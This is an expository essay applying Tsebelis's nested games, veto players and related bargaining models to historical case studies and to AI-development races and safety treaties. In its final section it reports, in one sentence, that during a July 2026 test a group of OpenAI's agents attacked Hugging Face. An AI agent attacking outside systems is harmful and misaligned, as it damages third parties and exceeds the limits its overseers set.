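Tsebelis later set nested games aside and asked the simpler question of whose agreement a policy change needs. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, calls each such person or body a veto player. Presidents, legislative chambers and the parties in a coalition government can all be veto players. They decide on the same policy in a single arena, and the theory concerns how much that policy can change.

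Whether a policy can change depends on the winset of the status quo, the set of policies that could defeat it. Put AI safety rules on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (very strict), with current rules at 2, and suppose everyone prefers rules closer to their own ideal. A president whose ideal is 6 would prefer anything between 2 and 10 to the current rules. If she also needs the agreement of an upper house whose ideal is 4, the range shrinks to between 2 and 6. If a lower house whose ideal is 3 must also agree, it shrinks to between 2 and 4. If a coalition partner whose ideal is 1 must agree too, the rules can't change.

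Tsebelis proves that neither adding a veto player nor moving veto players further apart along the same line ever enlarges the winset. But divisions inside a veto player, such as disagreement among a party's members, tend to make change easier. Putnam similarly finds that a divided country can be easier to make a treaty with than a united one. Suppose the options are a cap on computing power and mutual inspections. If 45% of voters would accept only the cap, 45% only inspections, and 10% either one, each treaty would pass with 55%. If 90% would accept only the cap, inspections could not pass.

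Tsebelis takes no view on whether stable policy is good, since that depends on whether the current policy is. If a country is already racing, each extra veto player helps keep it racing, even if the head of government and most of the public want to slow down. The same veto players would make a treaty harder to abandon once it was law. When veto players block a change, the policy stays where it was without anyone having made a seemingly suboptimal choice.

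### Issue linkage

Players link issues when they make one bargain conditional on another. Suppose inspections of AI laboratories are worth 3 to state A and cost state B 1, while looser controls on chip exports are worth 3 to B and cost A 1. B would refuse inspections on their own, and A would refuse the exports. As a package, the two measures leave each state 2 points better off. (Each would still like to collect its 3 points and not deliver, so the package needs enforcement or repeated dealings as much as any other bargain.)

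Putnam adds a kind of issue linkage that works through domestic politics, which he calls synergistic linkage. Suppose most voters oppose a policy, but some of them would accept it in return for jobs that depend on growth abroad. Only an international bargain could supply those jobs. His main example is the Bonn summit of 1978. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to extra fiscal stimulus worth 1% of national output, Jimmy Carter committed to freeing US oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan's prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, pledged new efforts to reach 7% growth.

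Inside each government, a powerful minority already wanted what the other countries were demanding. Schmidt acted reluctant to the end, though he privately favoured the stimulus and would have found it difficult, perhaps impossible, to enact without the summit. Anyone who watched only the summit would have thought he was giving way. Putnam concludes that foreign pressure was necessary but would have failed without those domestic allies. He admits that it is hard to establish what would have happened otherwise, but virtually every pledge was carried out, though the United States kept its pledge long after Germany and Japan had kept theirs.

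The leaders at Bonn made the connection themselves, and any of them could have refused, whereas the arenas of a nested game are connected whether or not anyone wants them to be. Voters don't need a leader's agreement to punish her for falling behind a rival. Synergistic linkage also doesn't change anyone's preferences. It adds an option that did not exist before, so of Tsebelis's four explanations for a puzzling choice, it is closest to the one in which the observer has overlooked a move.

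### Multimarket contact

A leader who bargains abroad and campaigns at home faces different people in each arena, but rivals can also face each other in several arenas at once. Economists have studied this among firms as multimarket contact, which *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact* defines as the presence of the same competitors across multiple markets. Firms that meet everywhere may keep prices high everywhere, because undercutting a rival in one city could start a price war in all of them. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, set out the conditions under which such contact makes collusion easier.

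The same reasoning applies to truces between states. Suppose two states meet repeatedly in arena A, perhaps trade, and arena B, perhaps AI. As before, a truce can last if the discount factor δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P).

| | T | R | P | Gain from cheating once (T − R) | Loss in each later round (R − P) | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena A | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Arena B | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
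| A and B, punished jointly | 10 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.625 |

If cheating in either arena ends the truce in both, a state that means to cheat may as well do it in both at once, which is why the last row adds up the other two. Now take a discount factor of 0.65. In arena A alone, restraint is worth 8.57 and cheating 6.86, so the truce holds with 1.71 to spare. In arena B alone, restraint is worth 5.71 and cheating 6.86, so the truce fails by 1.14. Put together, the surplus covers the shortfall and both truces hold. (S drops out as before, but it must be below −1 in arena B, or the states would do at least as well by taking turns to race.)

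Linking identical arenas adds nothing, because it doubles both the gain from cheating and the punishment. Two copies of arena A still need a discount factor of 0.5, and two copies of arena B still need 0.75. Linking helps only if the punishment in one arena is more than enough to deter cheating there, but that arena can be different for each state. Suppose one state's payoffs make cooperation easy to sustain in trade and hard in AI, while the other's do the reverse. At a discount factor of 0.65, each truce fails by itself because one state would break it, but both hold when linked.

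This rule about identical arenas assumes that payoffs add up. According to *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, taxes, managers' incentives and imperfect financial markets tend to make each extra unit of profit worth less to a firm than the one before. A firm's payoff in one market then depends on how it is doing in the others, much as in Tsebelis's games in multiple arenas, and multimarket contact always makes collusion easier. It may even sustain collusion in every market when no single market could have sustained it. For example, if a player values the square root of its total points across two copies of arena A, cooperation needs a discount factor of about 0.46 under separate punishment and about 0.41 under joint punishment. The threshold is lower under joint punishment because the gain from defecting in the second arena is worth less than the gain from the first, while losing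 both truces hurts more than twice as much as losing one.

There is some evidence that firms behave this way. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* found that airlines with little contact did not cooperate on fares, while those that served many markets together coordinated almost perfectly. Extra contact mattered only when airlines had little or moderate contact to begin with. The economists inferred this coordination from fares using a model of airline competition, which is weaker evidence than a recorded agreement.

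Linking issues can also do harm. At a discount factor of 0.55, the trade truce would hold by itself, but a joint truce needs at least 0.625, so states that insisted on linking the two would lose both. And if a state can mistake an accident for cheating, joint punishment means that a false alarm about AI also starts a trade war.

In the earlier example of a domestic gain, adding a second arena raised the discount factor needed for a truce. Here it lowers the discount factor needed in arena B, because the rival is also in the second arena and can take something away there.

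### A leader who turns down a good treaty

A leader might reject an AI treaty even though it would leave her country better off than an unrestrained race. Each idea suggests a different reason for her refusal and a different way to change her mind.

| Reading | Why she refuses | What would make her sign |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level game, blocked | She expects the legislature to reject the treaty | A secure majority for ratification |
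| Two-level game, bargaining | She is using the legislature's opposition to get better terms | Better terms on AI |
| Nested game | The treaty would pass, but refusing it is worth more to her at home | A change in her own stake, such as a safe re-election |
| Issue linkage | She wants a concession on something else | That concession, with the AI terms unchanged |
| Multimarket contact, no enforcement | She expects the rival to cheat, because it would lose nothing elsewhere | A penalty for cheating in another arena, such as trade |
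| Multimarket contact, punishment | The rival cheated in another arena and she is retaliating | An end to the other dispute |
| Veto players | A coalition partner whose consent she needs prefers the current policy | The partner's consent or replacement |

The most useful cases are those in which ratification is certain and the leader still refuses. Putnam describes how, in 1919, perhaps 80% of the American public and the Senate favoured the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, which Britain and France could accept. Woodrow Wilson refused them, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." The win-sets overlapped, so a blocked two-level game cannot explain the failure. To show that it was a nested game, one would still have to find an arena in which refusing benefited Wilson more than a ratified treaty would have, and Putnam doesn't identify one. He attributes Wilson's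 commitment to the treaty to his own conception of the national interest.

Her public explanation is weak evidence, because a leader who could get the treaty ratified but prefers not to has every reason to say that the legislature would never accept it. Putnam warns that outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a leader is unable or unwilling to get a deal ratified, and even the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in the other countries. Better evidence would be private vote counts, records of what she asked for in the talks, and whether her position moved when the legislature, the election calendar or the trade dispute changed. If she signs the same text soon after winning her last possible election, with the same legislature and no new concessions, the nested-games explanation looks strong.

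The timing of a vote count matters too, because a leader can shrink her own win-set. Putnam notes that rallying supporters behind a hard line may permanently change their attitudes and make a later compromise harder to ratify. A leader might attack a treaty for a year to win an election, then want to sign it when the legislature will no longer agree. A vote count at that point would suggest a blocked two-level game, even though she could have had the treaty ratified before her campaign.

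## What the original case studies showed

Tsebelis applied his approach to three puzzles from Western European politics. Activists in the British Labour Party drove out moderate members of parliament and sometimes lost the seat. Belgian leaders known for compromise started conflicts. French parties let the rival coalition win seats that their own partner could have taken. He chose cases with different actors, countries and subjects to show that the same few propositions about rational behaviour applied to all of them.

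### Why Labour activists risked losing seats

In July 1975 the local Labour Party in Newham North-East, in London, dropped its MP, Reginald Prentice, as its candidate, although he was a cabinet minister. Prentice joined the Conservatives, won a safe seat for them in 1979 and became a minister under Margaret Thatcher. His replacement gave up the Labour nomination just before that election, because activists thought he was not left-wing enough and would not back his election address. Another Labour candidate, Ron Leighton, won Newham North-East, although *Nested Games* says Labour lost the seat as a result.

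Bermondsey, also in London, is a better example. Hovi (1992), in *Patrick Dunleavy*, a review of three books, quotes Tsebelis's account of what happened there in 1983. Bob Mellish, the sitting MP, resigned under pressure from local activists, and their leader, Peter Tatchell, took the Labour nomination. Conservatives and former Labour supporters voted for the Liberal, who won what had been one of Labour's safest London seats by about nine thousand votes.

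The principal arena in this case is the contest between an MP and the activists who choose the candidate. The other is the competition between Labour and the Conservatives, both in the constituency and nationally. Tsebelis starts with a simple model of the principal arena and adds one complication at a time.

In the basic model, the MP and the activists interact only once. A simple version with invented payoffs has two moves. The MP decides whether to move left or stay moderate, and then the activists decide whether to keep or reject her.

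| What happens | Activists | MP |
|---|---|---|
| The MP moves left and the activists keep her | 5 | 1 |
| The MP stays moderate and the activists keep her | 2 | 2 |
| The MP stays moderate and the activists reject her | 0 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the party loses the seat after a rejection. If the MP has stayed moderate, the activists get 2 by keeping her and 0 by rejecting her, so they keep her. She can work this out beforehand, so she stays moderate. Rational activists never reject anyone in this game, which is why what the activists did in Bermondsey looks self-defeating.

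Tsebelis then adds a third player, the party's National Executive Committee (NEC), which could side with the MP against the local party. At first this makes the puzzle worse. Suppose the activists are certain to reject a moderate MP, but the NEC saves her with probability *o*. Her average payoff is then 2*o* if she stays moderate and 1 if she moves left, so the threat of rejection makes her move left only if *o* is below ½.

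The NEC may help explain why the revolts came when they did. Tsebelis argues that the major change in the Labour Party was the trade unions' move to the left in the 1970s, and that the rule changes activists won between 1979 and 1981 only reflected that shift. If the shift also made the NEC less willing to protect moderates, then *o* fell and MPs had more reason to fear their activists.

### How a losing fight can pay

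Repetition adds another complication. Activists who reject an MP today will deal later with other MPs, who will remember the rejection. Game theorists study this problem through the chain store paradox, which the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978.

A chain has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If he stays out, the chain gets 5 and he gets 1. If he opens and the chain tolerates him, each gets 2. If he opens and the chain starts a price war, each gets 0. These are the payoffs in the Labour table, with the chain in the activists' place and the competitor in the MP's.

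In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it tolerates the competitor, and he opens. A price war in the nineteenth town could not change that, so the chain tolerates the competitor there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, just as it did for truces with a known end date. Every competitor opens, and the chain collects 40.

But suppose the chain is ready to fight in the first 17 towns and tolerates competitors only in the last three. If the threat keeps competitors out of all 17, the chain collects 91. If ten open anyway and it fights them all, it still collects 41. The paradox is that this policy seems to pay better, yet it relies on a threat that a rational chain would not carry out, as competitors who know its payoffs can see.

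Tsebelis avoids the difficulty by dropping the assumption that MPs know the activists' payoffs. Some activists may be diehards who would rather lose the seat than keep a moderate. Others are pragmatists with the payoffs in the table. An MP cannot tell which kind she faces, so pragmatists can gain by acting like diehards.

With the payoffs above, an MP moves left if she thinks the chance of rejection is more than ½. Let *p* be the probability she assigns to the activists being diehards. If she is the last MP the activists will ever deal with, only diehards would reject her, so she moves left only if *p* is above ½.

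Now suppose a second MP will come after her. If pragmatists bluff by rejecting the first MP, they lose 2 points now, but they gain 3 later if the second MP takes them for diehards and moves left. They can't bluff every time, because the second MP would then learn nothing from a rejection. In equilibrium they bluff just often enough that, after a rejection, the second MP thinks diehards and pragmatists are equally likely. The first MP's total chance of rejection is then 2*p*, so she moves left if *p* is above ¼.

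Each further MP in the queue halves the threshold again. With ten MPs to come, the first gives way if she thinks there is more than about one chance in a thousand that the activists are diehards, so a very small doubt can be enough to make many MPs give way.

Tsebelis reaches the same conclusion in words. In the passage Hovi quotes, Tsebelis says that activists sent a signal and built a reputation for "toughness" each time they rejected a sitting MP. They could later use this reputation against MPs, who would not dare to be moderate, and against the NEC, which would hesitate to fight them.

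The number of conflicts is therefore a poor measure of who is strong. Earlier scholars had compared the power of local parties and national leaders by how often such conflicts broke out and who won them. Tsebelis objects that these are the wrong variables, and the chain store example supports him, since a feared chain may never have to start a price war. The same reasoning also makes his own claim hard to check, because if almost no MP is ever rejected, the activists may be either feared or harmless.

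### Safe seats and party competition

So far the model has assumed that rejecting the MP loses the seat, but in the second arena that depends on how strong the other parties are. Suppose a left-wing replacement holds the seat with probability *s*, and is worth 5 to the activists if she does. Rejecting the moderate now has an expected payoff of 5*s*, compared with 2 for keeping her, so rejection is better for the activists whenever *s* is above 0.4.

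In a safe seat, then, rejecting a moderate can be the best move even if the activists never play again. Bermondsey was one of the safest Labour seats in London. The activists may have wrongly expected to win it with Tatchell, or they may have known they could lose and thought the reputation was worth the risk. Bermondsey fits Tsebelis's account of apparent suicide only if the second explanation is right. The by-election result can't settle this, because both explanations are consistent with the loss, but minutes or letters from before the vote might.

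Party competition also changes what the MP stands to lose. Prentice found a safe seat in another party and a place in its government. If an MP loses so little by being rejected, the activists' reputation for toughness will not influence him, and they gain from rejecting him only if other MPs are watching.

### Does it matter that the mathematics stops?

Hovi likes Tsebelis's method of starting with the simplest model and adding to it. But he complains that Tsebelis stops using mathematics when he moves from the one-shot game with complete information to the repeated game with incomplete information, which is where it is most needed. Hovi does not think the mathematics would have changed the main conclusions, but it might have given the exact conditions under which the activists' and MPs' strategies are in equilibrium.

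The objection does little to weaken Tsebelis's claim that a reputation for toughness can be worthwhile. By 1990 game theorists had solved the chain store game with incomplete information, and the solution supports him. The objection is stronger against the claim that such a reputation was worthwhile in Newham or Bermondsey, because the solution's exact conditions show how much that depends on numbers he doesn't specify.

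Whether such a fight is worthwhile depends partly on how many later MPs the activists will deal with. In the example, a fight that loses the seat lowers their payoff by 2, and each later MP who moves left because of it raises their payoff by 3. If they will deal with only one more MP, the fight must raise her chance of moving left by more than 67 percentage points. With ten more, a rise of 7 points each is enough. A local party has one MP at a time and may keep her for decades, so it may deal with few later MPs.

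Activists across the whole country deal with many more MPs, but the activists who bear the losses from a fight are not the ones who gain from it. The chain owns all 20 shops, so it would itself gain from any rivals it deterred. If the Bermondsey activists lose their seat and frighten an MP in Leeds, the benefit goes mostly to activists in Leeds. Bermondsey's activists would have to care a good deal about the left's position in the whole party to fight rather than leave it to others.

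Alexopoulos (2005), reviewing the Greek translation in *Γιώργος Τσεμπελής, Εμφωλευμένα παίγνια*, points out that game theorists often treat a group as a unitary actor, and that Tsebelis takes no position anywhere in the book on how the members' aims combine into the group's choice. Alexopoulos thinks Tsebelis filled this gap a decade later with his theory of veto players, but that theory does little to explain why activists would make sacrifices for one another.

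With a more exact model, Tsebelis would also have known what to look for. If the activists' reputation influenced MPs, those elsewhere should have moved left after Newham, and those with activists most like Newham's should have moved furthest. The fights themselves are much weaker evidence, because activists who simply hated moderates would have picked the same fights.

Activists build a reputation through repeated selection contests, all within the principal arena. Competition between parties determines how much they stand to lose by fighting an MP, but the effect on future MPs makes the fight worthwhile. Someone who followed only the selection contests for twenty years could have explained most of what the activists did.

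### Why Belgian leaders started conflicts

The leaders of Belgium's Dutch-speaking and French-speaking communities have long shared power. Some political scientists attributed the resulting peace to the leaders' readiness to accommodate one another, and others to package deals, a form of issue linkage. Tsebelis argues that under either explanation, the leaders would have had no reason to start a conflict, yet they sometimes did. Neither explanation accounts for why Belgium needed special institutions to contain conflict.

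His principal arena is parliament, where the leaders deal with one another. Each leader also plays a game with her own followers, which changes her payoffs in parliament. In the table of weights given earlier, a leader in a game of chicken stops giving way once her weight on her followers' view passes ½. The weight was fixed in that table, but a leader can try to raise it by making speeches promising never to give in, so that she will lose more votes if she backs down.

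Suppose the Flemish leader stirs up her followers until her weight reaches 1, while the French-speaking leader's weight stays at zero. If he compromises, she now gets 8 by standing firm and 5 by compromising. If he stands firm, she gets 4 by standing firm and 3 by compromising. He can see that she will stand firm, so he compromises and gets 2 instead of 1. Counting only the payoffs in parliament, she gets 4, compared with 3 if both had compromised.

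He can do the same to her. If both stir up their followers, neither can back down, and each gets 1 in parliament. So deciding whether to stir up followers is itself a game of chicken, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. A leader may start a conflict because she expects, sometimes wrongly, that the other side will back down.

This tactic works only when a leader can rouse her followers. According to unsigned student notes on *Nested Games*, a weak source, leaders use it on issues that matter more to their own followers than to the other leader's. The other leader gives in because his followers hardly care. Package deals depend on the same difference in how much followers care, but a leader who can win an issue by rousing her followers doesn't have to offer anything in return.

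Tsebelis may be too quick to say that package deals leave no room for conflict. To trade, each side has to know how much the other cares, and each has a reason to exaggerate. A leader might provoke a crisis to prove her community really does care, much as a union may strike to prove its members will not accept a lower wage. This would produce conflicts like the ones Tsebelis describes, but only if her followers joined in.

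According to the same notes, leaders treat minor issues as a repeated game in which they return each other's favours. They may compromise every time, or take turns winning. With the chicken payoffs, compromise is worth 3, and taking turns also averages 3, since a win is worth 4 and a concession 2. If winning an issue one cares about is worth 5, taking turns averages 3.5. On major issues, no later favour is big enough to make up for conceding, so the leaders play as if there were only one round.

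### The failure of the Egmont Pact

The status of Brussels, a largely French-speaking city surrounded by Flemish territory, was one of these major issues. The Egmont Pact of 1977 was an attempt to settle it. Jans (2001) lists the pact and the Stuyvenberg agreement that followed it among the main episodes in Belgium's ethnic and national conflicts from 1960 to 1989. The pact failed. Prime Minister Leo Tindemans resigned in October 1978, before parliament had enacted it.

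According to the student notes, the leaders negotiated in strict secrecy but had to carry out the agreement in public. In the model, secrecy lowers the weight on followers' views. At a weight of 0.25, compromise gives a leader 3.5 and open conflict gives her 1.75, so she clearly prefers a deal. Once the text is public and the followers are angry, the weight may rise to 3, even though the pact's effects on Brussels are the same. Compromise then gives her 9 and conflict 10, so she would rather fight than keep the bargain.

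Another possible explanation, from the theory of two-level games, is that the leaders still wanted the pact but could not get it through, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. Each party leader's actions in 1978 would help distinguish this from Tsebelis's explanation. Putnam's fits a leader who kept defending the pact to the party's angry activists and lost, while Tsebelis's fits one who dropped it to keep the activists' support.

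In either case the leaders knew from the start that the secrecy would end. If they had reasoned backwards, as game theorists expect, they would have foreseen the reaction and either written a pact their followers could accept or not negotiated at all. Perhaps they misjudged how angry people would be, which is a reasonable guess about politicians who had spent months negotiating in private. But this explanation relies on the actors making a mistake, a possibility Tsebelis had set aside as unimportant.

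### Why French parties withheld votes from their partners

France elects its National Assembly in single-member constituencies with two rounds of voting. In the 1970s the dominant parties were the Socialists and Communists on the Left, and the Gaullists and the followers of President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing on the Right. The partners on each side competed with each other in the first round, and in the second the weaker was supposed to pass its votes to the stronger.

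Suppose that in one constituency the Socialists win 27% of the first-round vote, the Communists 24%, the Gaullists 28% and the Giscardians 21%. The Left has 51% to the Right's 49%, so the Socialist should beat the Gaullist in the second round. But if every Giscardian voter backs the Gaullist and more than one in twelve Communist voters abstain, the Right wins the seat. Why would a party let that happen?

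Other political scientists had tried to explain vote transfers by measuring the ideological distance between parties. According to Tsebelis, they predicted that Communists would always vote for Socialists, who were closer to them than the Right was. Socialists would be unreliable allies, because some of them felt just as close to the Right as to the Communists. The two right-wing parties, being closer together, would transfer votes better than the two left-wing ones. Tsebelis says that every party in fact transferred its votes at some times and not at others.

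His own explanation uses three arenas. The partners deal with each other nationally, the coalitions compete in each constituency, and the partners also compete with each other there. According to the 1988 article *Nested Games*, a coalition's cohesion depends on the relative size of the two coalitions and of the partners within each.

The switching condition shows why both sizes might matter. Let *V* be the value to the Communists of a Socialist winning the seat instead of a Gaullist, and *p* the probability that their votes decide it. Let *G* be what they gain if the Socialist loses, perhaps a better chance of leading the Left there next time. They do better to withhold their votes if *G* is greater than *pV*. The probability *p* is high when the two coalitions have nearly equal support. *G* is high when the two partners have nearly equal support, because a party that trails its partner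 by 20 points will not overtake it whatever happens in the second round.

With *V* at 5 and made-up values for the rest, the Communists would act as follows.

| | One partner far ahead (*G* = 1) | Partners nearly level (*G* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Coalitions nearly level (*p* = 0.5) | Transfer votes | Withhold votes |
| One coalition far ahead (*p* = 0.1) | Withhold votes | Withhold votes |

The same reasoning applies to a Socialist, a Gaullist or a Giscardian in the same position, and here Tsebelis disagrees with the ideological account. He expects a party's behaviour to change from one constituency to the next, and the parties to respond to local conditions in similar ways.

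### The 1978 test

Tsebelis tested this on the March 1978 parliamentary election, using constituency results from mainland France. He estimated how much vote transfers varied with the sizes of the coalitions and of the partners, controlling for the opponent's party. According to the article, all the parties behaved as the theory predicts. This is the strongest of the three cases because the rival theory made a different prediction for each party, and the same election could count against either theory.

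The statistics are simple, as he acknowledges. He treats each effect as a straight line, as a first approximation to a relationship that is probably curved. He also concedes that the errors in his estimates may be correlated, but argues that this only makes his tests stricter. That is right if the correlation is between the estimates for different parties. But if neighbouring constituencies resemble each other because of factors he left out, the usual tests may be too lenient.

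A more serious problem is that constituency totals don't track individual voters. Suppose four of the 24 Communists in the example stay at home in the second round, and four people who didn't vote in the first round turn out for the Socialist. The totals would still show a perfect transfer. Tsebelis acknowledges this but doubts that it matters much, because the electorate was so polarised. But people are more likely to vote when the result is in doubt. New voters would therefore make a coalition look more cohesive in close constituencies, where his theory predicts more cohesion, even if the parties behaved the same everywhere. Surveys that followed individual voters through both rounds would help.

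### Visible and invisible games

The 1978 test also found that parties behaved differently depending on whether the electorate could see the game between them, which Tsebelis had to explain separately. This fits the theory, because an audience adds an arena. A party that openly hands a seat to the other side may lose supporters who wanted their side to win, while one that just campaigns half-heartedly for its partner may escape blame.

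In Belgium, publicity made cooperation harder because followers wanted their leaders to stand firm. On the French Left, one would expect publicity to make cooperation easier, because voters mostly wanted to beat the Right. So whether secrecy helps rivals or partners cooperate depends on what their supporters want.

### Parties or voters?

A party can recommend a vote, campaign and withdraw its candidate, but in a secret ballot its supporters decide. A study by the French research institute IPP covered parliamentary and departmental elections in which a third candidate could qualify for the second round with the votes of more than 12.5% of registered voters. Third-placed candidates who qualified generally preferred to stay in, and a significant share of their supporters voted for them to express a preference instead of helping to choose between the top two.

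Such voters could account for many of the votes that partners failed to receive. But they aren't trying to affect the result, so they should behave the same way when the coalitions are nearly level, and they can't easily explain the pattern Tsebelis found. Voters who care about the result could explain it. A Communist who dislikes Socialists might vote for one only when the seat is at stake, whatever her party tells her. The effect of closeness in 1978 is therefore weaker evidence of strategy by the *parties* than it appears.

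The relative size of the partners seems a better sign of party strategy, but its effect also has a rival explanation. *No hard feelings?* (Willis and Indridason 2025) revisits Tsebelis's theory by looking at the first round, where partners are tempted to campaign against each other. If they do, the loser's supporters may be less willing to vote for the winner a week later. The fight is presumably fiercest where the partners are nearly level. The winner would then lose votes in the same constituencies that Tsebelis's theory picks out, but because the loser's supporters were resentful, even though their party wanted its partner to win.

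Willis and Indridason derive further hypotheses about when parties can resist that temptation, and extend the analysis to elections from 1958 to 2012. One election could not settle the question, and 1978 was unusual. The Communists and Socialists had fallen out over their joint programme only six months before, so their voters had particular reasons to distrust each other. The longer series includes elections in which the partners were on good terms, and others in which the Socialists had far outgrown the Communists. If vote transfers also varied with the local balance of forces in those elections, the quarrel of 1977 could not be the explanation.

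## Changing the rules instead of playing the best available move

The actors in all three case studies also changed rules. Labour activists won a rule requiring every sitting MP to seek reselection by her local party before each election. Belgium's leaders created institutions to contain conflict between the two language communities. In France, the Socialists brought in proportional representation for the 1986 parliamentary election, and the Right won and restored the two-round system. An observer who assumes the rules are fixed will misread an actor who is trying to change them.

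Tsebelis calls changing the rules institutional design, the second of his two kinds of nested game. The actor chooses among sets of rules, each with its own moves and payoffs, but the observer sees only the game played under one of them. Tsebelis says that an observer who knew about the other options would have agreed with the actor about which was best.

### Racing while asking for a law against racing

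Suppose two AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs (T 4, R 3, P 2, S 1), so both race and get 2. If the government fined each developer 1.5 points for racing, a developer whose rival restrained would get 2.5 by racing and 3 by restraining. A developer whose rival raced would get 0.5 by racing and 1 by restraining. Both would therefore restrain and get 3.

A developer can consistently race flat out while asking the government to stop it, because racing is its best response without the law, even though it would prefer to have the law. An observer who considers only the options "race" and "restrain" will think it a hypocrite. Developers in deadlock would lobby against the same fine, because with the earlier deadlock payoffs both would go on racing and get 1.5 instead of 3. A developer's view of an enforceable law, like its view of an agreement between rivals, is therefore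 some evidence of which game it thinks it is in, though weak evidence if the law has no chance of passing.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the industry as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, and more than a thousand employees of leading developers signed a letter making a similar point about competitive pressure. According to an article in Lawfare, one market leader has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

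The companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that American antitrust law could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust action may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. So an older rule, written to protect customers from cartels, has removed from the game an option that both developers might prefer.

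### Efficient, consolidating and new deal institutions

Tsebelis classifies institutions by whom they benefit. Efficient institutions serve all or almost all the actors. Redistributive institutions serve one coalition at the expense of another and come in two forms. Winners design consolidating institutions to protect their own position. "New deal" institutions split the existing coalition and turn losers into winners.

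He treats Belgium's power-sharing arrangements as efficient, the Labour rule changes as a new deal, and French institutions as consolidating, because each winning coalition in France adopted its own. Until 1981, only Labour's MPs chose the party leader. Once the trade unions had moved left, the activists had strong enough allies to end that monopoly.

A new deal needs at least three players. Suppose any two of three developers can get a rule adopted. The current rule gives A and B payoffs of 2 each and gives C −2. C proposes a different rule that gives B 3, C 1 and A −3. B and C both prefer it, so the coalition of A and B breaks up. C has to offer B more than B gets under the current rule, so the former losers rarely end up with the largest share.

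Tsebelis complains that most scholars study one type of institution and generalise from it. Economists tend to see institutions as efficient, and Marxists see them as redistributive. Moe similarly argues in *Power and Political Institutions* that the rational-choice theory of political institutions is a theory of cooperation that treats power as peripheral.

The type also depends on who counts as an actor. If the two leading developers agree to slow down, the agreement may be efficient for both of them but bad for customers, who wait longer and perhaps pay more. It may be very good for people who are neither developers nor customers but whom an AI accident would have harmed. Calling the agreement efficient, or calling it a cartel, therefore assumes a choice about whose payoffs to include.

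### What the actors know about the future

Tsebelis treats a change of rules as an investment, in which an actor gives something up now for later benefits without knowing what will happen in between. Suppose a developer loses 2 points this year by campaigning for a law that would give it 1 point in every later year. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later years are worth 9 points today, so the campaign is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 22%. For the leader in the earlier example, who might lose office and had an effective discount factor of 0.45, the later years are worth only about 0.8 points, so she wouldn't campaign even if she were certain to succeed.

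He says information about the future is also crucial to which type of institution actors choose. For example, two developers might have to choose between two laws. An even-handed law is worth 1 to each. A lopsided law is worth 3 to whichever developer is ahead when it takes effect and −3 to the other. A developer that thinks it has a probability *p* of being ahead values the lopsided law at 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 3, so it prefers that law only if *p* is above two-thirds.

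If neither developer is that confident, both support the even-handed law, so uncertainty about who will win favours efficient institutions. If one of them is nearly sure of staying ahead, it wants a law that consolidates its lead. Overconfidence can lead both to prefer the lopsided law, as when each thinks it has a 70% chance of leading, and the one that falls behind will regret it.

Actors may also keep a bad rule because changing it would hurt them elsewhere. Busch and Muthoo, in *Power and Inefficient Institutions*, argue that a new rule on one issue can weaken an actor's bargaining power on others, and that frictions prevent the winners from compensating it. A developer might accept safety inspections on their merits and still oppose them because the inspectors would learn things that weakened its position in a dispute over chip exports or copyright. This combines the two kinds of nested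 game, since payoffs in a second arena explain why the actor won't change the rules in the first.

### Riker and the art of political innovation

Tsebelis admits that this half of his theory is less rigorous. He derives and tests predictions about games in multiple arenas, but for institutional design he offers a classification and looks for examples that fit. He explains this by saying that new rules are innovations, and that a complete theory of innovation is difficult, perhaps impossible.

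The political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for the art of winning by restructuring a situation, such as by changing what people vote on or in what order, without changing anyone's preferences. The Finnish Communists did something close to this in 1956 when they chose which two candidates would reach the runoff. Riker thought the laws of heresthetic were unknowable. Tsebelis, who cites him, leaves open whether they are unknowable or only unknown, and says that institutions are too important to leave out of his book.

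An observer who adds rule changes to his list may still overlook rule-breaking. Shepsle uses examples from the US Congress to describe how rules arise and how the people they govern change them and sometimes break them. A developer that expects others to break a safety law won't value it at the 3 points in the example above.

### The rules AI developers proposed in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed new rules for his own industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and during a test in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

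He proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help to overcome legal obstacles. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), the plan included a request for an antitrust waiver so that the developers could discuss joint limits.

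Amodei's rivals quickly agreed, but to different things. In Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*, Sam Altman of OpenAI promises evaluators the same access, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says the details still need work, and Elon Musk of xAI says only that Amodei is right. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

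OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation three days before the essay (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). On 29 September, President Trump and six technology chiefs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

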